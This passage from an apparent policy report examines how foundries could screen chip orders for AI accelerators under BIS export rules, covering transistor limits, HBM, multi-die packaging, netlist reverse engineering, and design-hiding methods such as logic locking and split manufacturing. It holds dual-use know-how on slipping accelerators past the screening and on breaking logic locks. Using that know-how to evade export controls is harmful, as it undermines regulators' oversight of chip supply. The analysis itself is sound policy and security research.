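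Google's TPU v4 is a more troubling miss because Google built it to train large models and packaged it with HBM. Google reports 22 billion transistors on a die of less than 600 square millimeters and 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives a TPP of 275 × 16 = 4,400 and a performance density of at least 7.3, which is enough for 3A090.a. At 600 square millimeters, the transistor count estimated from area would be about 55 billion, too high for a foundry to clear the chip. But the rule lets the foundry count transistors from the layout instead, and the chip would pass unless that count is more than a third higher than Google's figure.

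BIS wrote that if a final product has fewer transistors than the limit, "it is very unlikely such item is an advanced AI IC". That is surely true of chips in general, since most chips with fewer than 30 billion transistors go into phones, cars and televisions. It is less reassuring when a designer is trying to keep an accelerator under the limit. The H100 has a TPP of about 198 per billion transistors. A chip with the same ratio and just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900.

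A lower limit would catch more of these chips, but it would also catch laptop chips. To catch the TPU v4, BIS would have to set the limit at 22 billion transistors or less, and Apple's basic laptop chips from the M3 onward would then fail. No limit can separate the two groups, because one accelerator has 22 billion transistors and one laptop chip has 28 billion. A designer who gets an accelerator through also gains less than one who obtains an H100, which has more than two and a half times the TPP of Groq's chip. Passing the count only removes the presumption that a chip is controlled, so a foundry that learns the chip's real TPP is 6,000 can hardly go on treating it as uncontrolled.

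### What high-bandwidth memory adds

Large AI models need fast memory because a processor typically has to read most or all of a model's parameters to generate each word or part of a word. HBM supplies the data quickly enough because thousands of short wires connect it to the processor. It is expensive, so consumer products rarely use it.

The rule defines the controlled kind of HBM by its "memory bandwidth density", bandwidth divided by the area of the package or stack. Anything above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter counts, whether or not it follows the industry's HBM standard, so renaming a product does not exempt it. A stack of HBM2E, the generation in Huawei's processors, delivers up to about 460 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 4.2 per square millimeter. A typical GDDR6 chip, the memory on gaming graphics cards, delivers 64 gigabytes per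 second from 168 square millimeters, or about 0.4.

A foundry may be able to tell that a die is meant for HBM without seeing the package, because the die needs a dedicated interface with contacts in the pattern that the memory stack requires. Huawei Central lists four HBM2 interfaces, each 1,024 bits wide, on the original Ascend 910 compute die. The foundry already knows what the interface is if the designer took it from the foundry's own library.

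HBM plays a small part in the rule's test. Through 2026, the limit is 30 billion transistors with or without HBM, and from 2027 the only difference is that chips without it have a higher limit. BIS could have refused to clear any advanced package that contains HBM. That would have caught the TPU v4, but also some network processors and programmable chips that use HBM for other purposes, and their designers would have needed another way to show what the chips do.

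Even that stricter test would miss Groq's chip, which has no HBM. But a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes, so holding it takes more than 300 of Groq's chips. A single H100, with 80 gigabytes of HBM, could hold the same model. A buyer who wanted to avoid HBM would need many more chips, and the foundry would see an unusually large order.

### Several dies in one package

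Designers increasingly divide a processor into several dies because small dies are cheaper to make without defects. For AMD's second-generation EPYC server processor, from 2019, TSMC made up to eight compute dies per package, with 3.9 billion transistors each, and GlobalFoundries made an input-output die with 8.3 billion. Neither foundry made a die anywhere near 30 billion transistors, but the finished package has up to 39.5 billion. Flagging it would also be a false alarm, because it is an ordinary server processor with a TPP of a couple of hundred.

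A designer could use the same technique to hide an accelerator. Suppose Huawei had split its 665-square-millimeter die into four equal parts. By the area estimate, each would have about 15 billion transistors, fewer than the XRING O1. The foundry would see four modest dies, or one modest die ordered in large numbers, but the finished package would contain about 60 billion transistors. Only whoever assembled the package would be certain to know the total.

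So the decisive count moves from the foundry to the packaging company, and neither has all the information alone:

| | Foundry that made a die | Packaging company |
|---|---|---|
| Process node | Knows | Has to ask the foundry or the customer |
| Die area | Knows | Can measure |
| Transistors on the die | Can estimate or count from the layout | Can estimate if it knows the node |
| Number of dies in the package | Knows only if it does the packaging | Knows |
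| HBM in the package | May see an interface on the die | Knows |
| Dies from other foundries | Usually does not know | Can see them, but not their layouts |

BIS expects the two companies to share what they know, and the packaging company then attests to the total transistor count. The accuracy of that attestation depends on what the packaging company has learned about the node. A 150-square-millimeter die would have about 4 billion transistors if made on a 16-nanometer process and about 21 billion on a 5-nanometer one. A package with four such dies would have about 17 billion or 83 billion. A packaging company that accepted the customer's word for the node could attest in good faith to a number that was wrong by a factor of almost five.

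The packaging company can avoid this by asking the foundry which process node it used. Foundries usually ship wafers straight to the packaging company, so it often knows whom to ask. If the customer delivers loose dies, the packaging company could have a laboratory identify the process. The 2025 rule does not require either step.

BIS says a foundry that packages its own dies will know "definitively" whether the final product exceeds the limit. That is true if the foundry made every logic die in the package. If the customer supplies a die made elsewhere, as AMD's design would require, the foundry has to ask about that die just as an outside packaging company would.

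Transistors are counted separately for each package, so a designer could connect many small packages on one circuit board and have each pass or fail on its own. Connections between packages are slower and use more energy than those inside one, so the designer would lose performance, especially in training, where processors exchange data constantly. Groq accepted a similar tradeoff when it spread models across hundreds of chips, and its systems ran trained models well enough to sell.

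## Recognizing an accelerator in a layout or netlist

Google's TPU v4, an accelerator, has fewer transistors than Apple's basic laptop chip, so to tell them apart a foundry has to look at what the transistors do. This requires reverse engineering, which means working out the circuit's function from its layout.

In most published work on real chips, researchers grind down a finished chip and photograph it layer by layer. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers and found that this work mostly concerns processes from 180 to 28 nanometers. Only four papers covered the three-dimensional transistors that advanced foundries have used for about a decade. A foundry can skip the photographs because it already has the layout. Almost all published methods for analyzing netlists also assume an error-free circuit, which a foundry has but photographs rarely provide.

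### From shapes to logic gates

In *ReGDS*, Rajarathnam, Lin and colleagues tested how much of a design someone inside a foundry could recover. They laid out a set of test circuits with TSMC's commercial 40-nanometer cell library, then tried to recover the logic gates using only the layout and the library. To find the transistors, they ran the ordinary layout-versus-schematic check, but replaced the designer's netlist with a dummy containing a single inverter. The comparison failed, but the program still wrote out every transistor in the layout and its connections.

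A program identifies the gates in a large network of transistors by searching it for small patterns, a technique called subgraph matching. A two-input NAND gate, for example, consists of four transistors connected in a particular way. The program takes each gate in the library as a pattern and tries to fit it onto the network one transistor at a time, backing up whenever a connection does not match.

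The extracted network does not show which way current flows through a transistor, so its two current-carrying ends can be listed in either order. The same gate can then appear as several different patterns. Rajarathnam and colleagues solved this by giving each pair of connected transistors a number that does not depend on the order. They add 32 if the control terminals are joined, 8 for each joined pair of current-carrying ends, 2 if a control terminal is joined to a current-carrying end, and 1 if both transistors connect to the power supply or ground. Two of the transistors in a NAND gate share both ends and connect to the power supply, so their number is 8 + 8 + 1 = 17 whatever order the program lists the ends in.

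With an older numbering scheme, the search recognized about 40 percent of the transistors in small circuits and ran for more than a week without finishing on circuits with more than roughly 3,000 transistors. The new scheme identified every transistor in all the test circuits, which ranged from 478 to 7.4 million transistors. Matching the largest, a RISC-V processor, took 16 minutes on a four-core desktop computer.

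Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 11,000 times as many. In the tests, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of transistors, so the same desktop would need about four months for an H100, and 200 of them would need less than a day. These estimates are probably too high, since a large chip repeats many of its blocks and the program could analyze each repeated block just once. Rajarathnam and colleagues left open how the more complicated rules of newer processes would affect the extraction. But designers of large chips already run a layout-versus-schematic check on the whole die before tape-out, so extraction at this scale is routine.

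A foundry can often identify a chip's gates without searching the whole layout for them. A layout file usually stores each standard cell once and then lists the positions where it appears. If the designer used the foundry's own cells under their usual names, the foundry can read the gates straight from the file. If the designer drew its own cells, the foundry can work out the function of each one from its transistors. It has to do this only once for each kind of cell, and a chip with billions of gates typically uses at most a few thousand kinds.

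### From gates to multipliers

A list of gates does not show which ones belong together. A chip stores a 16-bit number in sixteen one-bit registers, for example, but after synthesis nothing in the netlist marks them as one number. *HAL* (Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit that helps analysts reconstruct such structures. One component sorts registers into groups. Registers that hold the bits of one number usually respond to the same control signals, receive data from the same registers and send data to the same registers. The component therefore splits any group whose members differ in these respects, and repeats this until the groups stop changing.

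Another component of HAL searches the logic between registers for additions, subtractions, counters and multiplications by a constant, and uses a solver to prove each identification. It does not look for multiplication of two variables, the operation that matters in an accelerator. Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues had earlier developed algorithms that recover register files, counters, adders and subtractors from an unstructured netlist without an analyst's help.

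Adders are a good place to start looking for multipliers, because a multiplier is largely a grid of them. A full adder takes three bits and produces a sum bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and a carry bit, which is 1 if at least two are. In functional matching, a program can test any small piece of three-input logic by trying all eight input combinations and checking whether the outputs follow these rules. This finds the adder whichever gates the synthesis program used to build it, whereas subgraph matching finds only the gate arrangements in its library.

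To prove that a block multiplies, verification tools can turn each gate into a formula. If *a* and *b* are bits, an AND gate computes *ab* and an XOR gate computes *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. Twice the AND output plus the XOR output is *a* + *b*, so the two gates together add two bits. By substituting these formulas into one another, working from the outputs back to the inputs, a program can reduce a multiplier to the product of its two input numbers. Conventional equivalence checkers work bit by bit and struggle with circuits full of multiplication, as Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *RTLREX*.

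Their own program identifies arithmetic partly by experiment. It sets all inputs to zero to find any constant, then changes one input at a time, then two together. Suppose a block outputs 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), but 15 for (3, 5). Neither input has an effect when the other is 0, which suggests that the output depends on their product. A language model chooses further tests when the standard ones fail. In one circuit, an internal sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output while a sum of 512 contributed −512, so the model inferred that the circuit treats the sum as a signed 10-bit number. The program recovered exact descriptions of all 30 circuits in a 2022 design contest. But it works only on logic without registers, and a multiply-accumulate unit needs registers to hold its running total.

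### Neural networks that label gates

Graph neural networks offer a faster but less certain way to label a netlist. GNN-RE, a program that several later projects build on, treats each gate as a node in a graph. According to *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026), it starts with whether each gate connects to the circuit's inputs or outputs, how many wires enter and leave the gate, and how many gates of each type lie within two steps of it. The neural network repeatedly combines each gate's information with that of its neighbors, then predicts whether the gate belongs to an adder, a multiplier or something else.

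The network learns from circuits in which each gate's module is already known. To make these, researchers synthesize a design with its modules kept separate, label every gate with its module, and then merge everything into a flat netlist. Few companies will share real designs, so *Wrong Code, Right Structure* also uses circuits that language models wrote. A regulator could get more relevant examples by synthesizing open-source accelerators, such as Nvidia's NVDLA, with the foundry's own cell library.

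GNN-RE labeled more than 80 percent of gates correctly on circuits that combine multipliers, adders and other blocks, according to *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022). The circuits were small. The largest GNN-RE dataset used in *AppGNN* (2022) has 51,472 gates across 19 circuits, an average of about 2,700 per circuit.

Accuracy is likely to be lower on a commercial chip. Karadağ and colleagues point out that GNN-RE was tested on netlists in which the synthesis program had not merged logic across module boundaries, as it normally would to save space. *AppGNN* covers approximate adders, which give slightly wrong answers in exchange for a smaller circuit and use a different mix of gates from the exact adders in GNN-RE's training data. Some accelerators could use such adders, since neural networks tolerate small errors. Karadağ and colleagues also could not reproduce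 GNN-RE's key results from its published files, although they attribute such failures mainly to missing materials rather than errors in the original work.

Similar networks separate the registers that control a circuit from those that hold data. *ReIGNN* (2021) reports a balanced accuracy of 96.5 percent, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of register. *RELIC-GNN* (2025) claims to handle netlists with millions of gates, the largest scale among the learned methods described here. It found every control register in its tests, but about 70 percent of the registers it flagged as control registers were not.

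### Language models that rewrite a netlist as code

Language models can also turn a netlist back into something close to the designer's source code. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, first cut the netlist into cones, each containing all the logic that determines the next value of a group of related registers. Separate copies of a model rewrite each cone as compact code. A checking program either proves that the code matches the gates or returns an example where it does not, in which case the model may try again. Other copies combine the proven pieces. If a cone cannot be rewritten correctly, its original gates stay in place, so the model's mistakes make the result less readable but not incorrect.

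Cutting the netlist into cones makes recovery much more reliable. Efe and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the code was proven equivalent and eliminated more than 60 percent of the netlist's basic logic operations. Their method succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. They also changed how one circuit encoded its registers without altering its behavior. Successes with the whole netlist then fell from 10 in 10 to 1 in 10, while the method with cones still succeeded every time.

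One of the circuits was a small, 570-gate multiply-accumulate unit, the building block a foundry would be looking for. An earlier version of the method, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, recovered it in a single run and replaced all the basic logic operations with higher-level ones. Size does not reliably predict difficulty, though. The same model failed all three attempts at a controller with only 111 gates, which OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol recovered every time.

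The table compares the largest tests of each approach with a commercial accelerator:

| Step | Work | Largest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors to gates | Rajarathnam and colleagues | 7.4 million transistors | Every transistor assigned to a gate |
| Gates to labeled modules | GNN-RE | 51,472 gates in 19 circuits | Over 80 percent of gates correct |
| Gates to readable code | Efe and colleagues, final version | 4,909 gates | 1 of 4 runs succeeded |
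| Gates to readable code | Efe and colleagues, earlier version | 20,794 gates | 1 of 2 runs succeeded |
| For comparison | Nvidia H100 | 80 billion transistors | |

At four transistors per gate, the H100 would have the equivalent of 20 billion gates, about a million times as many as the largest circuit that Efe and colleagues recovered. Today's methods can't be expected to turn such a chip back into source code. But a foundry only needs to know whether the chip contains a very large number of multipliers, which is much easier to determine because the multipliers are nearly all alike.

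### What 300,000 multipliers look like

A chip that reaches a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 using 8-bit arithmetic must perform 4,800 ÷ (2 × 8) = 300 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second. At 1 gigahertz, a unit that completes one operation per clock cycle performs a billion per second, so the chip needs 300,000 units.

Huawei's original Ascend 910 can perform slightly fewer 8-bit operations per cycle than the array in the example. According to TechInsights, it has 32 cores, each with 4,096 units that can perform either one 16-bit or two 8-bit multiply-accumulate operations per cycle, for a total of 262,144 8-bit operations. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that each core measures 1.9 by 3 millimeters, including its local memory and control logic. Reaching 300,000 operations per cycle would take 37 such cores, which would cover about 211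 square millimeters, a quarter of the largest die that a lithography machine can print.

A chip with 37 identical cores appears in the layout as 37 identical rectangles. Place-and-route software mixes up the gates within a core, but designers normally finish one core and copy it. The file then usually stores the core once with a list of 37 positions, so a foundry can read the number of copies directly. If the designer has flattened the file, the foundry has to search for repeated geometry.

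The types of cell inside the rectangle give a further clue. An 8-bit multiplier built in the simplest way uses 64 AND gates and 56 adders, so 300,000 of them would need nearly 17 million adders. Rajarathnam and colleagues list the cells in eight of their test circuits. In c6288, a 16-bit multiplier, 220 of the 593 cells (37 percent) were in the category that contains adders, multiplexers and majority gates, compared with zero to about 8 percent in the other seven circuits. A foundry could make such a count for every block of a die without recovering anything about the design. The count would be only a rough screen, because synthesis programs can also build adders from simpler gates.

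The multipliers account for few of the transistors. The 16-bit c6288 multiplier has 8,942, and an 8-bit multiplier has a quarter as many partial products to add up, so it would need about 2,200. At that size, 300,000 multipliers would have about 670 million transistors, or about 2 percent of a die with 30 billion. Registers and accumulators would add to this, but most of the die would still be memory, wiring support and control.

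Labeling errors can make a chip appear to contain far more multipliers than it does. Suppose multipliers make up 5 percent of the logic gates in a phone chip, and a neural network finds 80 percent of those gates but also wrongly labels 10 percent of all other gates as multipliers. It would report that 13.5 percent of the gates belong to multipliers, and about 70 percent of those labels would be wrong. A foundry could avoid most of this error by using the labels only to decide where to look. It could take a suspicious block that appears many times, extract its netlist, test whether it multiplies, and then count the copies. None of the works described here tested that whole sequence on a chip the size of an accelerator, but each step involves a circuit of manageable size.

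Counting multipliers would catch accelerators that a transistor limit misses and clear chips that it wrongly flags. Groq's first chip is under the transistor limit but has more multipliers than the 300,000-unit example. Apple's M1 Max exceeds the limit, but its TPP would be well below every 3A090.a threshold even if a foundry assumed twice the real clock speed.

### What analysts have read from photographs of Huawei's dies

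Photographs of bare dies show less detail than a layout, but an expert can still learn a lot from the arrangement alone. Memory arrays appear as smooth rectangles, copied cores as repeating tiles, and connections to other chips as strips along the edges. A TechInsights report on the TSMC-made Ascend 910 identifies blocks for matrix arithmetic and interfaces for high-bandwidth memory.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes photographs published by an analyst known as Kurnalsalts. They show the Ascend 910's 32 cores in four clusters, with five interfaces to other dies. The later Ascend 910B appears to have 25 cores of a different design on a die 46 percent larger. CSET knew from technical documentation that the 910B used only 20 to 25 cores, but could not tell whether Huawei had built 32 and switched some off or had built fewer. The photographs suggest that Huawei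 built fewer, although a model with 20 working cores would still have some switched off.

A photograph at this scale does not show how many multipliers each core contains. The figure of 4,096 for the original 910 comes from Huawei's description of the chip. A foundry with the layout could count the multipliers itself.

### What the geometry does not give

The foundry could not read the clock speed from either design. TechInsights gives the Ascend 910's speed at 1 gigahertz, while CSET found that Huawei sold a faster model. The TPP figures below are the 16-bit speeds multiplied by 16:

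| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910 at 1 gigahertz | 256 trillion | 4,096 |
| Fastest Ascend 910 model | 320 trillion | 5,120 |
| Ascend 910B4 | 280 trillion | 4,480 |
| Fastest Ascend 910B model | 400 trillion | 6,400 |

If the models in each generation share a die, as their names and core counts suggest, each layout could produce chips on both sides of the 4,800 threshold.

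The 910B models also differ in how many cores work. Manufacturers often switch off cores after production, either because some are defective or to create a cheaper model, but the layout shows only the total number of cores. A foundry could calculate an upper limit on TPP by assuming that every unit works and runs at the highest speed its process allows. That limit would be enough to clear a phone processor or raise a question about an accelerator, but it would overstate the performance of many chips in between.

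Software also affects a chip's calculated speed. Each core of the original 910 has a smaller vector unit beside its main matrix unit. According to CSET, programmers apparently could not use the vector unit for machine learning, and Huawei left it out when calculating the chip's speed but included it for the 910B. Counting the vector units in the original 910 would have raised its top speed from 320 trillion to 340 trillion operations per second. Someone counting units in the layout would find the vector units in both chips but could not tell whether programmers can use them.

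### Graphics and signal-processing chips

Graphics processors contain the same kind of array, since games now use neural networks to sharpen images and generate frames. Nvidia sells its AD102 die, which has about 76 billion transistors, in the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card with a TPP of about 5,300, and in the L40, a data center card. It also made the RTX 4090 D for China, which uses the same die with more units switched off and has a TPP of about 4,700. A foundry inspecting the AD102 layout would correctly conclude that the die can do the work of an accelerator, but it could not tell which dies would end up in gaming computers. Nvidia itself would not know until it had tested and sorted them.

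Signal-processing chips also multiply and accumulate. A digital filter multiplies recent samples of a signal by a set of coefficients and adds the results. Rajarathnam and colleagues included two such filters among their test circuits. If the coefficients are fixed, the circuit multiplies by constants, which tools such as HAL can recognize. Radar and mobile-network equipment often uses coefficients that change, and those circuits look much more like part of an accelerator, but they are usually far smaller. AMD's VU13P, a large programmable chip used for signal processing among other things, has 12,288 hardware multiplier blocks, less than a tenth of the number of multiply-accumulate units in the Ascend 910.

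Purpose matters less for the most powerful chips, because TPP counts multiplications whether they serve a game, a radar or a language model. A signal-processing chip with 300,000 8-bit units at 1 gigahertz would have a TPP of 4,800 and meet the threshold too, so a foundry would be correct under the rule to flag it. The designer's intentions become decisive below 4,800, where the geometry is least informative.

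### Comparing an order with earlier layouts

A foundry doesn't need to understand a circuit to check whether it has made something similar for another customer. It already has the layouts of its earlier products, so it could calculate a short fingerprint of each large block from the shapes inside it and store the results. When a new design arrives, it could fingerprint the blocks the same way and look for matches. The search would take very little computation compared with the foundry's other checks on a layout.

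Most matches would be innocent, because many customers use the same memory blocks and interfaces from the foundry's library or from outside vendors. The foundry would have to exclude these shared blocks and look for ones that previously appeared only in one customer's chips. Customers may also object to having their designs compared with a competitor's, and the contracts that BIS mentions in the 2025 rule could prevent such comparisons. But a fingerprint reveals little about a design, so a foundry could probably offer terms that most customers would accept.

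Exact fingerprints work only if the block is unchanged. Moving a design to another process or running place-and-route again with different settings changes nearly every shape, even if the circuit's function stays the same. The foundry would then have to compare netlists, using the number and arrangement of registers, the sizes of the memories or the behavior of individual blocks. Karadağ and colleagues describe several ways of measuring the similarity of two circuits, but these produce a score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies questions.

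TSMC manufactured the original Ascend 910 for Huawei until 2020, so it had a reference for the order that reportedly came from Sophgo. Whether a search would have found a match depends on which die Sophgo ordered. If it was the original 910, as one press account said, the fingerprints would probably have matched across the whole die unless Huawei had redrawn it. The larger 910B die seems more likely, and there the comparison is much less favorable:

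| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Die size | 14.6 × 31.25 mm | 21.32 × 31.22 mm |
| Cores | 32 | 25, redesigned |
| Vector units per core | 1 | 2 |
| Shared on-chip memory | 32 MB | 192 MB |
| Multiply-accumulate units per core | 4,096 | Probably 4,096 |

The dimensions of the 910B come from a die that Tom's Hardware attributes to the Chinese foundry SMIC, so a TSMC version could have had a different size. XPU.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* describes the cores as revamped, and CSET reports that Huawei reduced the memories inside each core. With these changes and a new floorplan, few large blocks would have kept the same geometry, so a search for exact copies would most likely have found only common library parts.

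Comparing function would have had a better chance. CSET concluded that the core architecture of the two generations was very similar, and its formula gives 8,704 operations per cycle for each 910B core. The 4,096 units of the original core account for 8,192 of these, and the two vector units would explain the remaining 512. A core with a matrix unit of the same size, connected to its memories in a similar way, would have been a reason to look more closely, but not proof, since other companies could choose the same size. The interface to Huawei's input-output die might have been stronger evidence if Huawei kept it from one generation to the next, but public sources do not establish that it did.

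TSMC could also have compared the order with Sophgo's earlier chips. Designers reuse their work, so a new accelerator normally contains recognizable pieces of the last one, at least in the netlist. If TSMC had manufactured Sophgo's earlier AI chips and found nothing in common with the new die, it could have asked Sophgo who designed the new one. An honest customer might have bought the design or started from scratch, and could have shown records of either.

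The search would be most useful for catching a repeat of the same order. TSMC has the layout of the die that reached Huawei, so if another company submitted the same file, or a version with a few changed wiring layers, comparing fingerprints would find it at tape-out, before TSMC made any wafers. To avoid a match, a front company would have to pay for a new physical design each time, which takes a team of engineers many months for a large die.

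## Techniques that hide a design from its foundry

The methods for recognizing an accelerator assume that the foundry can read the whole circuit from the layout. Researchers have looked for ways to prevent this for almost two decades, because a designer has to give its most valuable file to a company it does not control. A dishonest foundry could make and sell extra chips, copy the design for a competitor, or alter it before manufacture. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) points out that designers have to trust the foundry to build exactly what the layout specifies.

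A designer can hide a design from a dishonest foundry by adding gates that need a secret key, dividing the layers between two foundries, or programming part of the chip after manufacture. These techniques also hinder an honest foundry that wants to know what it is making.

### Logic locking

The simplest lock is an XOR gate on a wire, with one bit of a secret key as its second input. The signal passes unchanged if the bit is 0 and is inverted if it is 1. An XNOR gate does the opposite. The designer adds many of these gates to the netlist, and the synthesis program merges them with the surrounding logic. The foundry makes the chips without the key, and the designer later stores it in tamper-proof memory on each one (Aksoy, Munir and Akleylek, 2026, *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography*). Any extra chips the foundry kept would lack the key and give wrong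 answers.

In 2015 researchers showed how to find the key with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that meet a set of logical conditions. *Generalized SAT-Attack-Resistant Logic Locking* (2019) explains that the attacker needs the netlist and one working chip. If a circuit computes "(a and b) or c", with an XOR lock after the AND gate and an XNOR lock after the OR gate, there are four possible keys. The solver looks for an input on which the remaining keys produce different outputs, and the attacker tries that input on the working chip. With a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the chip outputs 1, which rules out both keys whose second bit is 0. With all three inputs at 0, it outputs 0, which leaves one key.

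According to *Robust and Attack Resilient Logic Locking with a High Application-Level Impact* (2021), this method always finds a correct key if the circuit has no registers, though it may take a very long time. For circuits with registers, the attacker has to copy the logic once for every clock cycle under study. *Fun-SAT* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) estimates the number of copies in advance, which made its attack 90 times as fast as earlier ones on average.

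Lock designers responded with circuits in which each test of the working chip rules out only one wrong key, so a 64-bit key could take up to 2^64 tests. Other researchers broke these locks by finding traces of the key in the lock's structure. A later scheme fed the lock with the output of an AES cipher. Aksoy and colleagues noticed that the cipher's gates depended only on the key, so they could find those gates, remove them and solve the simple XOR lock that remained. They report that their own scheme, which hides the join between cipher and circuit, withstands the known attacks, though many earlier locks also looked secure when they were new.

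Classifying a locked chip is easier than stealing its design, because the foundry does not need the key. The foundry has no working chip at tape-out, so it cannot use the satisfiability attack on a new design. But if each test rules out only one wrong key, the locked circuit must produce the right output for almost every input, whatever the key. A foundry that used a random key to simulate a multiplier locked this way would see it multiply correctly nearly every time.

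Karn, Mankali and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logic Encryption*, tested whether locks stop a neural network from recognizing what a circuit does. They used GNN-RE, the gate-labeling program that also appears in work on unprotected designs, and gave it 13 standard test circuits of 182 to 10,696 gates:

| Protection | Recognition score (100 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| XOR and XNOR gates, placed at random | 60 |
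| Multiplexers that choose between a true and a false wire | 57 |
| Lookup tables in place of gates | 29 |
| Karn and colleagues' own "logic encryption" | 26 |

The first two locks change the circuit only near the added gates, so most of it stays recognizable. A lookup table hides more because it replaces an original gate. Eight key bits set a three-input table to any of 256 functions, and the layout looks the same for all of them.

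The method behind the last result hides less from an inspector than that result suggests. Karn and colleagues encrypt a description of the circuit, build a scrambled circuit from the encrypted description and add a second circuit that corrects its outputs. According to their formulas, the key determines only whether signals at the outputs of these two circuits are inverted. With a wrong key, the chip therefore computes the original function with some output bits flipped. One of the test circuits is a 16-bit multiplier. If a foundry simulated it with both inputs at 0, the correct product would be 0, so every 1 in the output would mark a flipped bit. The experiment measured only recognition from the circuit's structure and included no such simulation.

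Locks also make chips larger and slower. The multiplexer scheme lengthened the slowest path through the test circuits by 472 percent on average, which would cut the clock speed to less than a fifth. That slowdown would reduce an accelerator's total processing performance (TPP) from 4,800 to about 840, below every 3A090.a threshold. The other schemes slowed the circuits far less. On one large test circuit, two earlier cipher-based locks produced designs with 11.6 and 59.8 times the area of Aksoy and colleagues' version. These ratios would be much lower for a single lock on a billion-gate chip, since the cipher does not grow with the chip, but a single lock would also hide very little of the design.

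### Split manufacturing

In split manufacturing, an advanced foundry makes a chip's transistors and lower wiring, typically up to the third metal layer. A foundry that the designer trusts then adds the upper layers, whose wiring is much coarser and does not need an advanced foundry. *Rethinking Split Manufacturing* (2017) traces the idea to IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The advanced foundry sees what *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) calls a "sea of largely unconnected gates", while the second foundry sees wiring without gates.

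The placement of the gates still reveals a good deal about the missing wires, because place-and-route software puts connected cells close together to keep the wires short. An attacker can match loose wire ends to likely partners nearby. One such attack, which treated the matching as a network-flow problem, defeated most of the protections that researchers had proposed by 2017. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (2020) also says that a plain split may not be secure enough.

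Basic split manufacturing adds no transistors, but the designer has to find two foundries whose layers fit together, move half-finished wafers between them and settle who is responsible when a chip fails. Additional protections usually move cells or lengthen wires, which slows the chip and increases its power use.

Split manufacturing would do little to hide an accelerator's design. An 8-bit multiplier of about 2,200 transistors occupies roughly 24 square micrometers on a 7-nanometer process, so the missing end of any wire inside it is only a few micrometers away. The advanced foundry would also see every adder cell, memory array and copy of the core, since these are all in the layers it makes. A foundry can also often buy the finished chip once it is on sale and examine the upper layers, although the usual analysis of split manufacturing assumes that the attacker cannot get one.

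### Reconfigurable logic

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip made of lookup tables and switchable wires, and a configuration file determines what circuit it forms. A designer can embed a small FPGA in an ordinary chip, map a secret module onto it and send the foundry the layout without the configuration. Researchers call this redaction. Companies already sell embedded FPGAs, mostly to customers who want to change a function later rather than hide it.

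Redaction is in principle the strongest of these techniques because the function is absent from the layout. *ALICE* (2022) explains that the whole configuration file acts as the key, which gives a satisfiability solver far more bits to recover than a typical lock does. However, *Not All Fabrics Are Created Equal* (2021) tested different arrangements of lookup tables and wires against such solvers and concluded that the length of the configuration file is an inadequate measure of security.

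Redaction makes the hidden part of a chip larger and slower and increases its power use. In 2007 Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto compared circuits built from an FPGA's lookup tables and registers with the same circuits in standard cells. The FPGA versions took about 35 times the area, ran three to four times slower and used about 14 times the dynamic power. Newer tools reduce this overhead by tailoring the reconfigurable block to the module it replaces. *NuRedact* (2026) reports up to 9 times less area than ordinary redaction.

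An 8-bit accelerator with a TPP of 4,800 at 1 gigahertz has 300,000 multipliers, which need about 670 million transistors, or some 7.4 square millimeters at 7 nanometers. Hiding them at 35 times the area would take about 258 square millimeters. Because the hidden multipliers would also run three to four times slower, the chip would need three to four times as many to match its performance, or 770 to 1,030 square millimeters. Even the lower figure is close to the 858-square-millimeter limit for a single die, and it leaves out registers, memory and the rest of the chip.

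If the best saving in *NuRedact* carried over in full, the multipliers would shrink to around 100 square millimeters and fit. This estimate is optimistic because the saving is a maximum and the starting point is a different kind of circuit. The power penalty would remain, and the foundry would see an enormous reconfigurable area beside the large memories. FPGA makers avoid much of the penalty by building in fixed multiplier blocks, but a foundry can count those in the layout.

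Redaction tools target small, valuable modules. *ARIANNA* (2025) automates the choice of modules and assumes that a malicious foundry can recover everything left in ordinary logic.

### What an accelerator would still show

None of these techniques hides the die size or the process. Locks and reconfigurable blocks add transistors, which brings a design closer to the 30 billion transistor limit. The SIA has asked BIS not to count "dummy" transistors, the non-functional ones that designers add so that the wafer polishes and etches evenly. Lock gates are functional, so they would count even if BIS agreed.

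The high-bandwidth memory interface would stay recognizable too. A designer could hide what the cores compute, but not that there are 32 identical ones.

A foundry can also often see that a design is locked. Karn and colleagues assume that an attacker can tell lock gates from ordinary ones, since lock gates must connect to the source of the key. The foundry could therefore treat any area it cannot read as if it were filled with multipliers, and calculate the highest TPP the chip could have. A phone chip with a small secret block would pass, but the designer of a large, mostly unreadable die would have to provide the key or the configuration file to clear it. The burden would fall mainly on honest designers of large programmable chips, which can take on many functions by design.

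A finished product has to work, so its performance is easier to establish than the purpose of a locked layout. To catch designers who overstate or understate a chip's specifications, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests comparing the chip with known ones, or scanning its layers to work out operations per clock cycle and measuring the clock speed separately, perhaps from electromagnetic emissions. This would supply the clock speed, which a layout lacks, but only after some wafers have been made.

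### Why customers object to inspection

Most customers do not lock their designs and instead rely on contracts and the foundry's reputation. TSMC promises customers the same protection they would have in their own factories. According to TSMC's *Information Security*, its security certification covers inserting licensed blocks into customers' layouts and preparing mask data, so TSMC already handles the files that an inspection would use.

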